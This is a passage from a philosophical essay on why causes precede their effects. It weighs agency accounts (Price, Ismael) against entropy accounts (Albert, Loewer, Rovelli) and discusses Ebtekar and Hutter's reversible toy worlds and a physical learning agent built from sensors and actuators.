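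Price replies that anyone who intervenes does so from some standpoint, and that a human standpoint comes with knowledge of the past and ignorance of the future. Because all humans share this standpoint, they agree about causes and easily forget that they have one. Given that standpoint, it is a matter of fact which relations are causal. By 2017 he had concluded that Woodward's objective account of causation and his own subjective one did not differ much.

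Evans and colleagues read Ismael (2015) as making this more precise by arguing that the world contains a fixed structure of facts about what varies with what, and that an agent's limitations determine how it divides that structure into causes and effects. Evans added in 2020 that an agent's standpoint includes its physical abilities as well as its orientation in time. An agent equipped only with a light source and a light detector would model only optical relations. Woodward accepts part of this, since he claims objectivity only once somebody has chosen the variables and the level of detail. Evans and colleagues use a simple physical model of a learning machine to argue that the agent needn't be human. This answers the charge of "anthropomorphism" but not that of "subjectivism", since they accept that agents in regions with opposite entropy gradients might never agree about which events were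 the causes.

Fernandes wants a more objective account than this. Her condition concerns what a decision *would* be evidence for, so an earthquake can have effects even if no one ever deliberates about it. Tamsin's decision is also evidence for Tod, who doesn't share her point of view. But if no real agent could decide on an event, Fernandes has to imagine an agent without a body. Where earlier conditions already settle the event, she breaks its links with the past and keeps its links with the future, except those that run through the past. She admits that this looks somewhat artificial, and justifies the choice of direction by the orientation of real agents. In these cases, the direction comes from agents and not from the earthquake itself.

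*Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) raises a worry similar to Woodward's, but about language. It argues that our experience of agency can't fully explain when we talk in causal terms. That seems plausible when we talk about earthquakes, but it is a weaker objection to an account of how an agent models its own actions, where there is always a decision to start from.

### Why not act for the sake of the past?

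Price's disagreement with Ismael concerns such actions. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael argues that the future seems open to us because we are part of the world we represent, and because that world has an entropy gradient. An agent's beliefs affect its actions, and so affect what the beliefs are about. She calls this interference. Interference runs towards the future for the same reason that we have records of the past, since an action's effects are records that it happened. An agent who knows that walking on sand leaves footprints can walk there to leave some.

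Price accepts this as an explanation of why we can affect the future, but objects that it doesn't explain why we can't affect the past. Physics supplies evidential links in both directions, and a person's choice of doughnut is correlated with their childhood. Why shouldn't an agent exploit that link too? Price thinks Ismael must appeal to the agent's own orientation, in which deliberation comes before the action and breaks its link to the past.

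In her *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael wrote that she disagreed with little in the commentaries and restated her view that interference and an entropy gradient together make sense of an open future. She has argued elsewhere that, if entropy was low in the past, the present large-scale state of the world already accounts for any correlation between an action and earlier events. If that argument works, it fills Price's gap without mentioning deliberation.

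Price's explanation also has a gap. Deliberation can break the link to a Berlin childhood only if it is not a product of that childhood. A woman's upbringing may well shape her tastes, and her tastes may shape her choice. The link then breaks only if she already knows her tastes and what they reveal, as Gina is supposed to, or if something other than her tastes decides the choice. Deliberating before acting doesn't guarantee either condition. Price needs the choice to be independent of whatever the agent doesn't yet know about the past. That independence is a fact about how agents are related to their surroundings, and it is close to the independence that the lamp example required of its early inputs.

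So the agency account explains something, but it also moves part of the problem into the agent. Price and Weslake more or less accept this, allowing that the Past Hypothesis might be needed to explain why there are deliberators like us. But they compare this to the distinction between left and right. Low entropy in the early universe may help explain why there are creatures who tell left from right, without being part of what "left" means. That is a fair reply about the meaning of "cause". But the physics behind the agent still matters for explaining what an agent needs in order to *have* a causal model, and Fernandes is right to trace that explanation back through memory.

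Moving the problem is still useful because it allows an agent's orientation in time to differ from its environment's. Price imagines agents who intervene in a virtual world where entropy falls. Their actions would affect later states of that world, in the agents' own sense of "later", and not earlier ones. The office window example suggests that this difference would not last if the virtual world had reversible laws and nothing restored the fall in entropy. The first time an agent opened a window there, entropy would begin to rise around it, and the virtual world would start to take on the agent's orientation.

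## Does the growth of entropy explain why actions affect only the future?

Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer think the low entropy of the early universe explains why an act should be independent of what came before it. Neither the definition of an intervention nor the standpoint of a deliberating agent explained this. Albert and Loewer start from the three assumptions that accounted for the half-melted ice cube: time-reversible laws, the Past Hypothesis, and a uniform probability over all the microstates (exact arrangements of every particle) that fit the universe's low-entropy beginning. A macrostate is a coarse-grained state that covers a great many microstates.

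### How a low-entropy start settles the past

Albert illustrates the argument with billiard balls on a frictionless table. Suppose ball 5 is now at rest, and we want to know whether it hit anything in the last ten seconds. We would need the position and velocity of every ball on the table to work this out by running Newton's laws backwards. But if we know that ball 5 was moving ten seconds ago, we can conclude that it must have hit something without looking at any other ball.

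The ball's stillness is then a record of the collision, and its earlier motion is the ready state that lets us read the record. We usually know about a ready state from some other record, which needs its own ready state. This regress has to stop somewhere, and Albert stops it at the initial state of the universe, which he calls the "mother" of all ready conditions.

The same example applies to control. Suppose we hold fixed that ball 5 was moving ten seconds ago, and imagine changing something now. We could change whether ball 5 *will be* in a collision by nudging almost any other ball, if the layout is right, but to change whether it *has been* in one, we would have to alter ball 5 itself. Albert says that the future has many more "causal handles" than the past. People directly control only a tiny part of the world, such as the positions of their fingers, so they are very unlikely to control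 one of the few handles on the past.

The example works the same way in both directions of time. If we somehow knew that ball 5 would be moving ten seconds from now, a future collision would be just as certain. Albert accepts that evidence for a "future hypothesis" might be found one day, and that people might then learn to remember the future. On his account, the asymmetry exists because our world seems to have a special condition at only one end.

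Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, turns this into a rule for decisions. He treats a decision D as an event in the brain too small to show up in the present macrostate M, so that M leaves open which decision someone will make. "If I decided D, the probability of B would be x" is then true if

P(B | M, D) = x

where the laws and the Past Hypothesis are taken for granted. If D is a bet on a coin landing heads and B is winning, x is ½. Loewer pictures the possible large-scale histories as a tree that branches mostly towards the future. The present macrostate may leave a good chance of rain tomorrow and a good chance of none, but it contains records of whether it rained yesterday. Replacing one decision with another can therefore change the probability of later events a great deal without changing the probability of recorded earlier ones.

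### Screening off the past

Ismael uses the same ingredients for a test that needs no agent. She takes the reversed surgery described earlier, which looks for differences before the intervention instead of after it. If entropy was low in the past, she argues, there will be none. The present macrostate already fixes every past event that left a macroscopic record, so a change in the variable adds nothing. In statistical terms, M "screens off" an act A from an earlier event E:

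P(E | M, A = 1) = P(E | M, A = 0)

There is no matching condition at the other end of time, so influence can spread into the future.

The lamp example shows how much this depends on the records. Suppose the habitual presser, who presses when the lamp is already on, now errs one time in a hundred, whether the lamp is on or off. A press makes it 0.99 probable that the lamp was on before, and the lack of a press makes it 0.01 probable. Now suppose we can also feel the bulb, and warmth is an infallible sign that the lamp was on. If the bulb is warm, the probability is 1 with or without a press. The warmth screens off the press from the lamp's earlier state, even though the habit still links the two.

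But if the bulb's warmth is also misleading one time in a hundred, the probability that the lamp was on, given a warm bulb, is 0.9999 with a press and 0.5 without one, because the warm bulb and the missing press are equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions. With three independent traces as reliable as the bulb, all showing that the lamp was on, the probability without a press rises to 0.9999. So Ismael's argument depends on plenty of traces as well as a low-entropy past. That seems a safe assumption for most events that people care about.

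### Is the direction an artefact of coarse senses?

The screening depends on the macrostate, and at the microscopic level the laws determine the past and the future equally. Ismael therefore asks whether actions seem to affect only the future because our senses happen to pick out large-scale variables. She concedes that other variables, for which actions would seem to affect only the past, are easy to define. We could take all the microstates of an ordinary macrostate, follow them for a hundred years, reverse the particles' motions and call the resulting set a "macrostate". The set would be scattered in fine threads among the possible microstates, but it would be mathematically valid.

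She answers by asking which variables a physical creature could use, given that it needs sensors and limbs and has to learn what its actions do. Large-scale variables are useful to it because they carry records. For example, a deer that can read the signs of a recent lion hunt will do better than one that can't. Microscopic detail would rarely help, since predicting a system from its particles also requires knowing about every stray air molecule that might hit it.

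Ismael borrows a rule from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith about when an organism benefits from responding to a cue. His example is sea moss that could grow spikes all the time, or only when it detects a chemical given off by sea slugs. Responding to the chemical is better than the best fixed policy only if the chemical is a reliable enough cue. Ismael thinks microscopic cues would seldom pass this test for a creature that already had large-scale ones.

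This explains why creatures like us perceive the world as we do, but it doesn't rule out creatures that perceive it differently. Ismael leaves open Rovelli's conjecture that a world as complex as ours should contain some coarse-graining that reverses all these features.

### Taking the stone out of the pond

Rovelli asks what would have happened to a pond if a stone had not fallen into it. In the actual history, the water is still until the stone hits, and then rings spread outwards and fade.

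Suppose we remove the stone and hold the past fixed. The water was still before, and it stays still.

If we instead remove the stone and hold the future fixed, the rings still spread out from the same spot, although nothing has hit the water. Newton's laws allow this, but only if the water was already moving in just the right way. Presumably rings would have been closing in on the spot from the banks, driven by molecules that happened to push in step. Rovelli says that this history certainly exists but "looks strangely implausible to us", because we know that disturbed water settles down. Only the history with the same past fits the world we live in.

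He attributes the difference to energy. The stone carries far more than kT, roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling at temperature T. For a 10-gram pebble moving at 3 metres per second, the ratio is about ten billion billion. This energy passes to the nearby water, spreads out in the rings and ends up as heat. The rings come after the impact because they are a stage in evening out an imbalance that existed before it.

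Without an entropy gradient, the difference between past and future disappears. This is why a stone with an energy of only about kT has no detectable effect and a frictionless collision has no preferred direction in time. Rovelli attributes the collision's lack of direction to the absence of coarse-graining. Entropy is not defined for an exact description, so an alternative history with the same future is no less plausible than one with the same past.

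### Is entropy the only possible source?

Rovelli also offers a general proof that causation gets its direction in time from the entropy gradient. His premises are that causation has such a direction and that the gradient is the only source of it compatible with physics.

The argument depends on its list of candidates being complete. Loewer remarks that nobody seriously thinks the weak interaction explains why actions affect only the future, because the processes involved are so rare. A better candidate to add is the assumption of uniform probability. A universe could start with low entropy and still behave strangely if its particles were arranged in exactly the right way. The uniform probability makes such arrangements overwhelmingly unlikely at the early end of time, much like the independence that the lamp's early inputs needed. The direction seems to come from the low-entropy start and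 the uniform probability together. Ebtekar and Hutter also derive the growth of entropy from causal structure, so we can't tell which explains the other just by showing that they go together.

Adlam (2023), in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence Is Not Statistical*, proposes a source for the direction of influence that doesn't involve entropy. If one device sent a 0 or a 1 forward by an hour, another sent it back by an hour, and someone flipped the digit between the two, the starting value would have to be both 0 and 1. She argues that physics must make such loops impossible, not just unlikely, so our inability to affect the past can't be statistical. She suggests that the output of a process can feed only into processes with the same direction in time. People are processes that turn memories into actions, so their actions can affect only what lies in the direction in which they deliberate.

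This would explain why all processes must agree on a direction, but a world where they all ran the other way would be just as free of contradictions. Something else must explain why memory and deliberation run in the direction they do, and that could still be entropy. Adlam's complaint about statistics also seems too strong. Loewer's probabilities apply only to complete histories that obey the laws, and no such history contains a contradiction, so the probability of a contradiction is zero.

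Adlam has a stronger point about microscopic events. If the asymmetry came only from large-scale records, experiments on single particles might show some influence on the past, and none clearly has. Loewer accepts that a different decision would go with a different microscopic past, but denies that this gives anyone control, because nobody could know which difference went with which decision. *The Asymmetry of Influence* takes a similar view, holding that we can influence the past in several respectable senses, which people ignore because they have little practical use. This view explains why we lack control, but not why quantum mechanics specifically forbids sending signals backwards in time, as Adlam points out it does.

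### Does an open future follow from low entropy?

Frisch (2005), in *Counterfactuals and the Past Hypothesis*, accepts the entropy explanation of why milk mixes into coffee, but thinks it doesn't extend to actions. Low entropy at the start doesn't by itself show that the future is open. When gas escapes from one half of a box, it fills the whole box whatever the small differences in its initial microstate. Small differences generally stop mattering as entropy rises. Decisions can matter only if some systems magnify small differences, which is an extra assumption.

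Not everything behaves like that, either. In Frisch's example, flipping a switch causes a light to go on, but the walls absorb the light, the person forgets having flipped the switch, and soon the large-scale state of the world is the same as if nobody had touched the switch.

He is right that the extra assumption is needed, and Loewer makes it openly when he says that the asymmetry also depends on how our bodies magnify small differences in the brain. But the light switch is less of a problem than it looks, because the brain and arm do the magnifying and the switch doesn't have to. One decision leads to light a second later and the other to darkness, which is enough for the decision to make a difference, even if no trace of it remains the next day.

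Frisch's other main objection concerns large-scale events that are not decisions. Suppose a billiard ball is in the corner pocket, and we ask whether it would still have been struck if it hadn't rolled in. Suppose also that one in a million balls found in a pocket was put there by hand. Given the ball's present position, the chance that nobody struck it is about one in a million. But if we add that it didn't roll in, that chance rises to close to 1. A past event can therefore be nearly certain given the present and still seem to depend on a later event.

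Loewer deals with such events by going back to the last moment when something as small as a decision could have led to them and working forwards from there. Frisch asks why decisions should have this special role in our idea of causation. That is a fair question about causation in general, but it matters less for an agent that wants to know what its own decisions will do.

### Events that left no trace

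If records of the past are what prevent us from affecting it, we might seem able to affect a past event that left no records. *Backward Causation: Harder Than It Looks* (Stradis, 2022) discusses a well-known example. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no trace, and someone has just kept a finger still. On Albert's account, as Stradis reconstructs it, a present event causes a past one if the past event happened and would not have happened without the present one. In the most similar world where the finger moves, there is still no trace of Atlantis, so Atlantis very probably never existed there. On this account, then, keeping the finger still probably caused Atlantis.

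Albert replies that nobody could detect a case like this. Stradis answers that there would be far too many of them, since the past is full of small events such as a carp splashing in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty. He proposes that traces scatter without disappearing. The splash makes a wave, which startles a dragonfly, which is then eaten by a frog. Each later trace is weaker evidence of the splash, but there are more of them. As with the lamp, several imperfect traces can together give near-certainty if they are independent. He doesn't prove that traces always multiply, and he allows that a speck of dust falling on Mars might leave none.

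Loewer's rule avoids the problem without relying on scattered traces. Given the present macrostate, Atlantis is very improbable if the finger moves and just as improbable if it doesn't, so the decision makes no difference to Atlantis's probability. The puzzle comes from comparing a known fact in one case with a probability in the other. An agent making a choice has no reason to compare them this way, because it has the same information about both options.

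### When the act is itself the record

A harder case, also from Frisch, involves a pianist who never makes mistakes. The score repeats a melody with a different ending each time. The pianist can't remember whether this is the first or second time through, but playing the second ending would reliably indicate that the melody had been played twice. If there is no other record of how many times it was played, does the pianist's choice of ending control the past?

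Fernandes's example, as Stradis describes it, adds a reward. An expert swats only when a fly has just passed her face, and a scientist watching on a slightly delayed video screen will pay her if a fly did pass. Should the expert swat to get the money?

Stradis replies that other traces nearly always exist, in the brain or in the light leaving the window. Ismael replies to similar examples that the link to the past disappears when the act is an intervention. Fernandes concludes that the explanation must mention deliberation, since an agent can't use links to the past once its deliberation has a direction. Someone who swats for the money will swat whether or not there is a fly, so her swat is no longer evidence of a fly.

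This is close to Price's point about a woman who chooses a doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin. A registry in Berlin may hold a record of where she grew up, and that record screens off her choice in Ismael's sense. But if she has never seen it, her choice could still be evidence *for her* of where she grew up. Ismael notes that no real agent knows the whole macrostate, so an agent needs its choices to be independent of the facts it can't see. Low entropy in the past doesn't guarantee this, so the entropy argument needs supplementing. Price is right to that extent, though he agrees that agents depend on the entropy gradient for their existence and orientation.

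### Acting where there is no gradient

An agent could still have effects in an environment at equilibrium. Rovelli's pond was near equilibrium before the stone arrived, and the stone brought the imbalance with it. An agent with its own supply of energy could likewise disturb such an environment, and the disturbances would come after its actions and then fade. But the agent would find no records of anything that happened before it arrived, and to learn from its own effects, it would have to keep records somewhere that was not at equilibrium.

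Some environments, however, follow exact mechanical laws and are fully visible to the agent, such as a simulated billiard table. The agent's actions there could have large and lasting effects, but a rule for working out the earlier state from the later state and the action could be as accurate as a rule for predicting the later state. The agent could still use a causal model with a direction, by taking the state it has just observed as given and trying to change the next one. That direction would come from the order in which it observes and acts, as with the toggle lamp, and entropy would matter only through the machinery it uses to observe and act.

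## Can a causal direction emerge in a model world whose laws are reversible?

Nobody has rigorously derived a causal direction from realistic laws of physics. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore built toy worlds, which they call causal multibaker maps, that are simple enough to allow proofs. The laws of these worlds are deterministic and reversible. Yet an observer who can't see the finest detail finds chance events, causes that come before their effects, and records of the past but not of the future.

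### Stretching, cutting and stacking

The name comes from the baker's map, which moves the points of a square in the way a baker works dough. Stretch the square to twice its width and half its height, cut it down the middle, and stack the right half on top of the left. A point (x, y), with both coordinates between 0 and 1, moves to

(2x, y/2) if x is less than ½

(2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise

Points from the left half fill the bottom of the new square and points from the right half fill the top, so no two points land in the same place. We can undo the step by cutting the square at half its height, putting the top beside the bottom, and squeezing the result back into a square. Ebtekar (2021) points out in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* that this inverse is the same map with x and y swapped.

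The map is easier to follow in binary. If x = 0.101 and y = 0.01 (5/8 and 1/4), then one step later x = 0.01 and y = 0.101. The first digit of x has moved to the front of y, the remaining digits of x have shifted left, and the original digits of y have shifted right.

Suppose an observer can see only the first digit of x, which tells them which half of the square the point is in. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, each digit is 0 or 1 with probability ½, independently of the others. The observations then look like a series of coin tosses, although the starting point determines them all.

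The starting distribution doesn't have to be uniform. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1/8, its first three binary digits are 0, and each later digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ebtekar proved more generally that, for any starting distribution that has a probability density, the behaviour the observer sees approaches a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one.

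A multibaker map attaches a visible state to the square. At each step, the next digit determines how that state changes. The digits are like dice rolled in advance and placed on a conveyor belt. Used dice move away on the other side but stay on the belt.

### A walk and its record

Ebtekar and Hutter's first example has two systems, a position and a memory, which both start at 0. Each die shows 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Three events follow:

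1. The position changes by r₁ − 1, where r₁ is the first die. It therefore moves by −1, 0 or +1, each with probability 1/3.
2. The memory copies the position.
3. The position changes by r₂ − 1, where r₂ is the second die.

An operation called exclusive-or copies the position into a memory that holds 0. Repeating the operation erases the copy, so the copying is reversible. If the dice show 2 and 0, the position goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and the memory holds 1.

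If we ignore the dice, we get a causal graph of the kind Pearl uses. The starting position has an arrow to the second position, which has arrows to the final position and to the memory's new content. The memory's old content also has an arrow to its new content. Each event has its own rule, independent of the other rules.

This independence fails backwards in time. Forwards, the last step is −1, 0 or +1 with probability 1/3 each, whatever happened before. Backwards, however, a walk that started at 0 and ended at 2 must have been at 1 before the last step. If it started at 1 instead, it is equally likely to have been at 1 or 2. The backward rule for the last step has changed, although we changed only the starting position. The same test determined the direction of the lamp's arrows.

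The walk would look even stranger in a film played backwards. The position would step to exactly the number in the memory without any contact between the two. The memory would then go blank, and the position would return to 0 every time. Ebtekar and Hutter call these events "miracles". They happen because the used dice remain in the unseen detail and are correlated with the position and the memory.

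### Arrows that run the other way

Ebtekar and Hutter's "dual model" starts from a final state and applies each event's table of probabilities in the opposite direction. This requires every event to be "doubly stochastic", which means that the probabilities of reaching any given state from each possible previous state sum to 1. The walk meets this condition because a step can reach any position from that position itself or from either neighbour, with probability 1/3 each.

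The original lamp fails the condition because a press leads to "on" with certainty from both "off" and "on", so the probabilities of arriving at "on" add up to 2 instead of 1. A multibaker map of this lamp would need another system to record whether the lamp was on before the press. The toggle lamp meets the condition without one.

If the dual model starts at time 3 with the position and the memory both at 0, it is an exact mirror image of the original, with causes at time 3 and effects at time 0. But suppose it starts from the visible state in which the original *ended*, with new dice. It does not then retrace the original history, as this example shows:

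| Time | Original: position | Original: memory | Dual: position | Dual: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the dual history, the position happens to stay at 0 between time 3 and time 2. It therefore doesn't match the number in the memory, so the exclusive-or fails to wipe the memory. In general, the dual's position at time 0 is the sum of four independent steps and can be anywhere from −4 to 4. Ebtekar and Hutter compare this to trying to unstir a cup of coffee by reversing the path of the spoon.

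The two models have the same laws and differ only in when the dice are independent of everything visible, which is time 0 for the original and time 3 for the dual. Ebtekar imagines doing the same to the real world by keeping its present large-scale state and replacing all the microscopic detail with a random sample. The future would look as plausible as before. If we then worked out the past from the new state, the planets would still have followed roughly their old orbits, but a shattered vase would never have been whole.

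In both models, the position affects the memory but not the reverse. As with the rolling ball's velocity and position, this one-way link is not enough to give time a direction.

### Entropy and records

Entropy here means Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the visible state is. The position's entropy is 0 at the start, about 1.58 bits after one step and about 2.20 bits after two. Entropy cannot fall in a Markov process whose events are all doubly stochastic. The events in these worlds are doubly stochastic because the microscopic law is reversible, so the law's reversibility is part of the proof that the visible behaviour is irreversible.

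Ebtekar and Hutter extend the result to a system A that interacts with another system B. The uncertainty about A that remains once we know B can't fall, on three conditions:

- Only A and B influence A.
- Nothing outside B influences B.
- The events that change A are doubly stochastic, and no single event changes A and B together.

The entropy of A on its own can fall, because B may hold information about A. For example, a device with a copy of the position could use that copy to move the position back to 0.

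Their definition of a record requires the state of one system to depend on the state of another at a different time, *whatever the second system's dynamics are*. The memory qualifies as a record of the position at time 1, since it would hold the right number however that position came about. A weather forecast doesn't qualify, because it relies on a model of how the weather changes.

Under this definition, there are no records of the future. Whatever the memory contained before the event, some rule for the steps leading up to the event would make that content wrong. In the example, the last step is independent of the memory's content. To learn the position from the memory, someone also has to know how the memory works and that it started at 0. If its starting content were completely random, its later content would give no information about the position.

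The growth of entropy is not enough to prove that two systems can gain information about each other only if something connects them. Suppose two isolated bits both start at 0 and later take the same random value. Each bit's entropy rises from 0 to 1, and so does the pair's, so no entropy has fallen. Yet each bit now carries perfect information about the other. The data processing inequality, a different theorem that follows from the causal graph, rules this out.

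### Which explains which?

Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that the causal arrow is fundamental and derive the growth of entropy and the existence of records from it. Albert, Loewer and Rovelli instead start from entropy and derive the causal arrow from it. Ebtekar also uses the data processing inequality to argue against the physicist Sean Carroll's claim that the growth of entropy is the only reason the past and the future differ at the large scale.

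The two-bit example shows that growing entropy is not enough, but it doesn't show that causal structure is more basic than the world's initial state, because the causal graph comes from the independence of the dice at the start. Ebtekar accepts this. In his account, the fundamental asymmetry at the microscopic level is the initial condition, and at the visible level it is a forward rule that is local and the same everywhere. He regards these as two equally valid descriptions of the same thing.

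Albert and Loewer don't rely on growing entropy alone either. They also assume a uniform probability distribution over microstates, which plays much the same role as the dice, so the two positions are more similar than they seem.

Researchers still disagree about how much this assumption achieves. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) object in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that an argument from a "typical" starting state works only once. It shows that entropy will not fall below its initial value. But later states are no longer typical, since they carry traces of earlier ones, so the argument gives no reason to expect entropy to keep rising. For that, we need every later step to behave as if the state at that point were typical. The conveyor belt guarantees this by supplying an unused die each time. When real systems behave this way is still an open problem.

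### A second law for causes

*The Causal Second Law* (Gyenis, 2026) also derives an entropy law from causal regularities, but without dice or causal graphs. It starts from coarse-grained descriptions such as "a burning match in a house full of flammable material". A cause is "robust" if almost all the states it covers evolve, in a certain time, into states covered by the effect. The "causal entropy" of a description is the volume of the states it covers, without the logarithm in Boltzmann's formula.

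The laws of mechanics preserve phase-space volume, so the cause's states occupy as much volume after they evolve as before. Nearly all of these evolved states must lie among the effect's states, so the effect's causal entropy is at least as large as the cause's.

An effect has strictly more causal entropy than its cause when it has several possible causes. A lit match, a lit lighter or an electrical spark can burn the house down, so the set for "burned-down house" must include the results of all three. This can hold even when causes sometimes fail. If the sets for the match and the lighter have equal volumes and lead to the effect in 51% of cases on average, the effect still has more causal entropy than either.

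But Gyenis acknowledges that this law does not give causation a direction in time. His framework counts whichever state of affairs determines the other as the cause, even if it comes later. In the random walk, for example, a position of 0 guarantees that the position one step later is between −1 and 1. If every microscopic state counts equally, it guarantees the same for the position one step *earlier*. In both directions one position allows three, and causal entropy rises from "cause" to "effect". Gyenis shows that, trivial cases aside, causal entropy never falls in time if and only if causes always come before their effects, so we have to assume one to derive the other. He therefore doubts that arguments like Rovelli's can succeed until someone explains where thermodynamics gets its direction in time.

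Gyenis's notion of a cause is also too broad for an agent that plans. If a footprint guaranteed that someone had walked past, it would count as the cause of the walk, but an agent can't make someone have walked past by making a footprint. Gyenis doesn't claim that his notion suits planning, since his approach makes no reference to agency or manipulation. Ebtekar and Hutter's graphs do distinguish signs of an event from means of bringing it about, but only because they have fixed the end of time at which the dice are independent.

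### Agents inside the model

Ebtekar and Hutter agree with Pearl that a graph can be causal only if it models just a part of the universe. If we leave the position out of the example, the memory's change at time 2 looks like an intervention, and each possible position corresponds to setting the memory to a different value. An agent that controlled the position could affect the memory's later content but not its earlier content.

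Their discussion of agents is informal. They treat a decision as the output of an algorithm that estimates the results of several actions and picks the best. The output need not be random, whereas Rovelli's choices are random and produce entropy. They suggest that natural selection favours such algorithms because the imagined alternatives correspond to real competitors that respond differently to the same situation. An agent that can imagine itself as each competitor, and then act like the most successful one, has an advantage.

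Selection of this kind needs rules that stay the same from one generation to the next. In these worlds the forward rules can stay the same, while the backward rules generally change. Anything that learns should also need stable rules. In the walk, a learner that works out the forward rule from the first step can use it for the last step, but the backward rule for the first step is "go to 0", which is useless for the last.

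Ebtekar and Hutter mention one possible exception to forward-looking choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein have argued that agents that reason about one another can benefit from choosing as if their choices could affect the physical past. Newcomb's problem has this structure. The predictor's forecast depends on knowing how the agent decides, so it is not a record in the strict sense. The argument that an agent can't change what is on record therefore doesn't settle what to do in this case.

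### Is the special start the asymmetry?

The independence of the dice doesn't require low entropy at the start, because Ebtekar and Hutter allow the visible state to start in any distribution. But the dice alone don't give time a visible direction. Suppose the walk is on a ring of eight positions, and the position and the memory both start with completely random values. Going backwards, the last step is then −1, 0 or +1 with probability 1/3 each, whatever the memory contains, and the visible history has the same statistics in both directions. A visible direction requires the visible state to be away from equilibrium at the same moment that the dice are independent of it.

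Both requirements can be stated without the words "earlier" or "later". If we impose both at one moment and apply the reversible laws in both directions, entropy grows and records build up on both sides of that moment. If the state at that moment is smooth but uneven, the two arrows of time may be unclear close to it. Agents on either side would remember events nearer to that moment and plan for events further from it. The two sides resemble the distant regions Price imagined, except that each has its own causal direction, which a visitor could discover from the statistics.

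The model therefore shows what kind of initial condition would be enough, but not why our universe should have one. Ebtekar and Hutter draw no definite conclusions about real physics, because their microscopic laws are artificial. The shift supplies a fresh die exactly when an event requires one, and the modeller decides in advance which systems interact and when. In the real world, chaos or quantum effects might supply the randomness.

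Within the model, at least, the asymmetry comes from the initial condition, although the special moment has no direction of its own. Ebtekar compares the past to "down", which always points towards the centre of the Earth. The past is likewise whichever direction leads back to the special moment.

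## What physical asymmetry does a machine use when it learns from its own actions?

Ebtekar and Hutter only sketch the agents in their toy worlds. The physicists Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel described an agent in more detail in the 2020 version of *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, which they revised with the philosopher Peter Evans in 2023. Their "causal agent" is a machine that draws on a power source and gives off heat, which keeps it far from equilibrium. It has sensors, actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors) and a learning machine that connects the two.

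Each sensor or actuator has a low-energy state and a high-energy state. A sensor stays in the low-energy state until something outside the agent pushes it into the high-energy one, so the world does work on the sensor. An actuator stays in the high-energy state until something inside the agent releases it, and then it does work on the world. In a mechanical version of the sensor, an incoming particle knocks a pendulum arm upwards and a ratchet catches it. In the actuator, the arm starts out raised, and the agent pushes the catch aside so that the arm falls and knocks a particle out. Both devices then return to their starting states and give off heat.

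Milburn and colleagues write that these asymmetries "must be built into the physical construction of sensors and actuators". But the direction of energy flow does not reliably distinguish sensors from actuators. A set mousetrap detects a mouse by releasing stored energy, so by this test it would be an actuator. It counts as a sensor because the trigger comes from outside, which is also part of their description. The trap and the pendulum both need a ready state, like any other recording device.

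The 2020 version adds that reversing time would turn a sensor into an actuator. This is right about the moment of triggering, since a reversed film of the sensor would show its arm falling and knocking a particle away, but wrong about the time between triggerings. Reversing the film doesn't change the share of time the sensor spends in each state, so it would still spend most of its time in the low-energy state, where an actuator can't do anything. The surrounding particles would have to jostle the arm upward just in time for it to strike.

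### Learning about a hill

Their main example is a source that fires one particle per time step at a small hill. The particles move without friction. A low-energy particle rolls back to the source, while a high-energy particle goes over the top and into an absorber on the far side. The agent records A(n) = 1 if it fired a high-energy particle at step n and 0 if it fired a low-energy one, and S(n) = 1 if the particle came back and 0 if not. S is therefore always the logical NOT of A.

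The machine's goal is to lose as little energy as possible. If p(n) is the probability of firing a high-energy particle at step n, the learning rule is

p(n+1) = (1 − l A(n)) p(n)

where l is the learning rate. With l = 0.1, every high-energy shot cuts p by a tenth, and a low-energy shot leaves it alone. Starting from p = 0.5, ten high-energy shots bring p down to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. This takes about 34 steps on average. The next ten high-energy shots take about 96 steps, because the machine learns only from its mistakes and makes fewer and fewer of them.

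Milburn and colleagues also give a continuous-time version, in which p falls exponentially with the number of high-energy shots so far. Its derivative is −λ A p, where λ is the learning rate, but they print −λ A. Without the p, each high-energy shot would subtract a fixed amount, so in steps of 0.1 the fifth shot would bring p to 0 and a sixth would make the probability negative. The omission looks like a slip, since their other two formulas are correct.

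A bigger problem is that S doesn't appear in the rule. If the hill were high enough to turn back every particle, the machine would still give up high-energy shots, even though it lost no particles by them. The rule builds in a behavior that happens to suit this hill. Replacing A(n) with A(n) × (1 − S(n)) would fix this, because p would then fall only when a high-energy particle failed to return. The 2020 version avoided the problem by rewarding the machine for each particle that came back.

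With that repair, the machine learns what its actions do. The energy of each shot is random and independent of the hill, much as a coin toss made the presser's actions independent of the lamp. The correlation between A and S in the records therefore equals the effect of an intervention. This step of the argument does not depend on heat.

### Settings and wiring

In the general design, the machine copies each action record into an "emulator", which predicts what the sensor will record. A comparator checks the prediction against the actual sensor record, and the machine uses any error to adjust the emulator.

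For the hill, a single artificial neuron is enough. It takes an input x, which is 1 or −1, and gives the output 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−c(wx + b)))

Here w is a weight, b is a bias and c depends on how noisy the device is. With b = 0, a negative w gives the NOT function and a positive w repeats the input. If w is 0, the output doesn't depend on the action, which would be the correct model for a hill that turned back either every particle or none.

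Milburn and colleagues claim that causal relations "just are" settings like w and b. Two machines with the same hardware and surroundings will have different records because their shots are random, but they will end up with similar settings.

Taken literally, this would mean that a machine could never be wrong about causes. Suppose w starts out positive, so the emulator predicts that high-energy particles return. They don't, and the comparator registers an error. The prediction is wrong because of the hill, which is not a setting. A footnote in the revision suggests the more modest claim that the settings are the parameters of the agent's causal model. That seems right, and a question about an agent's *model* requires nothing more.

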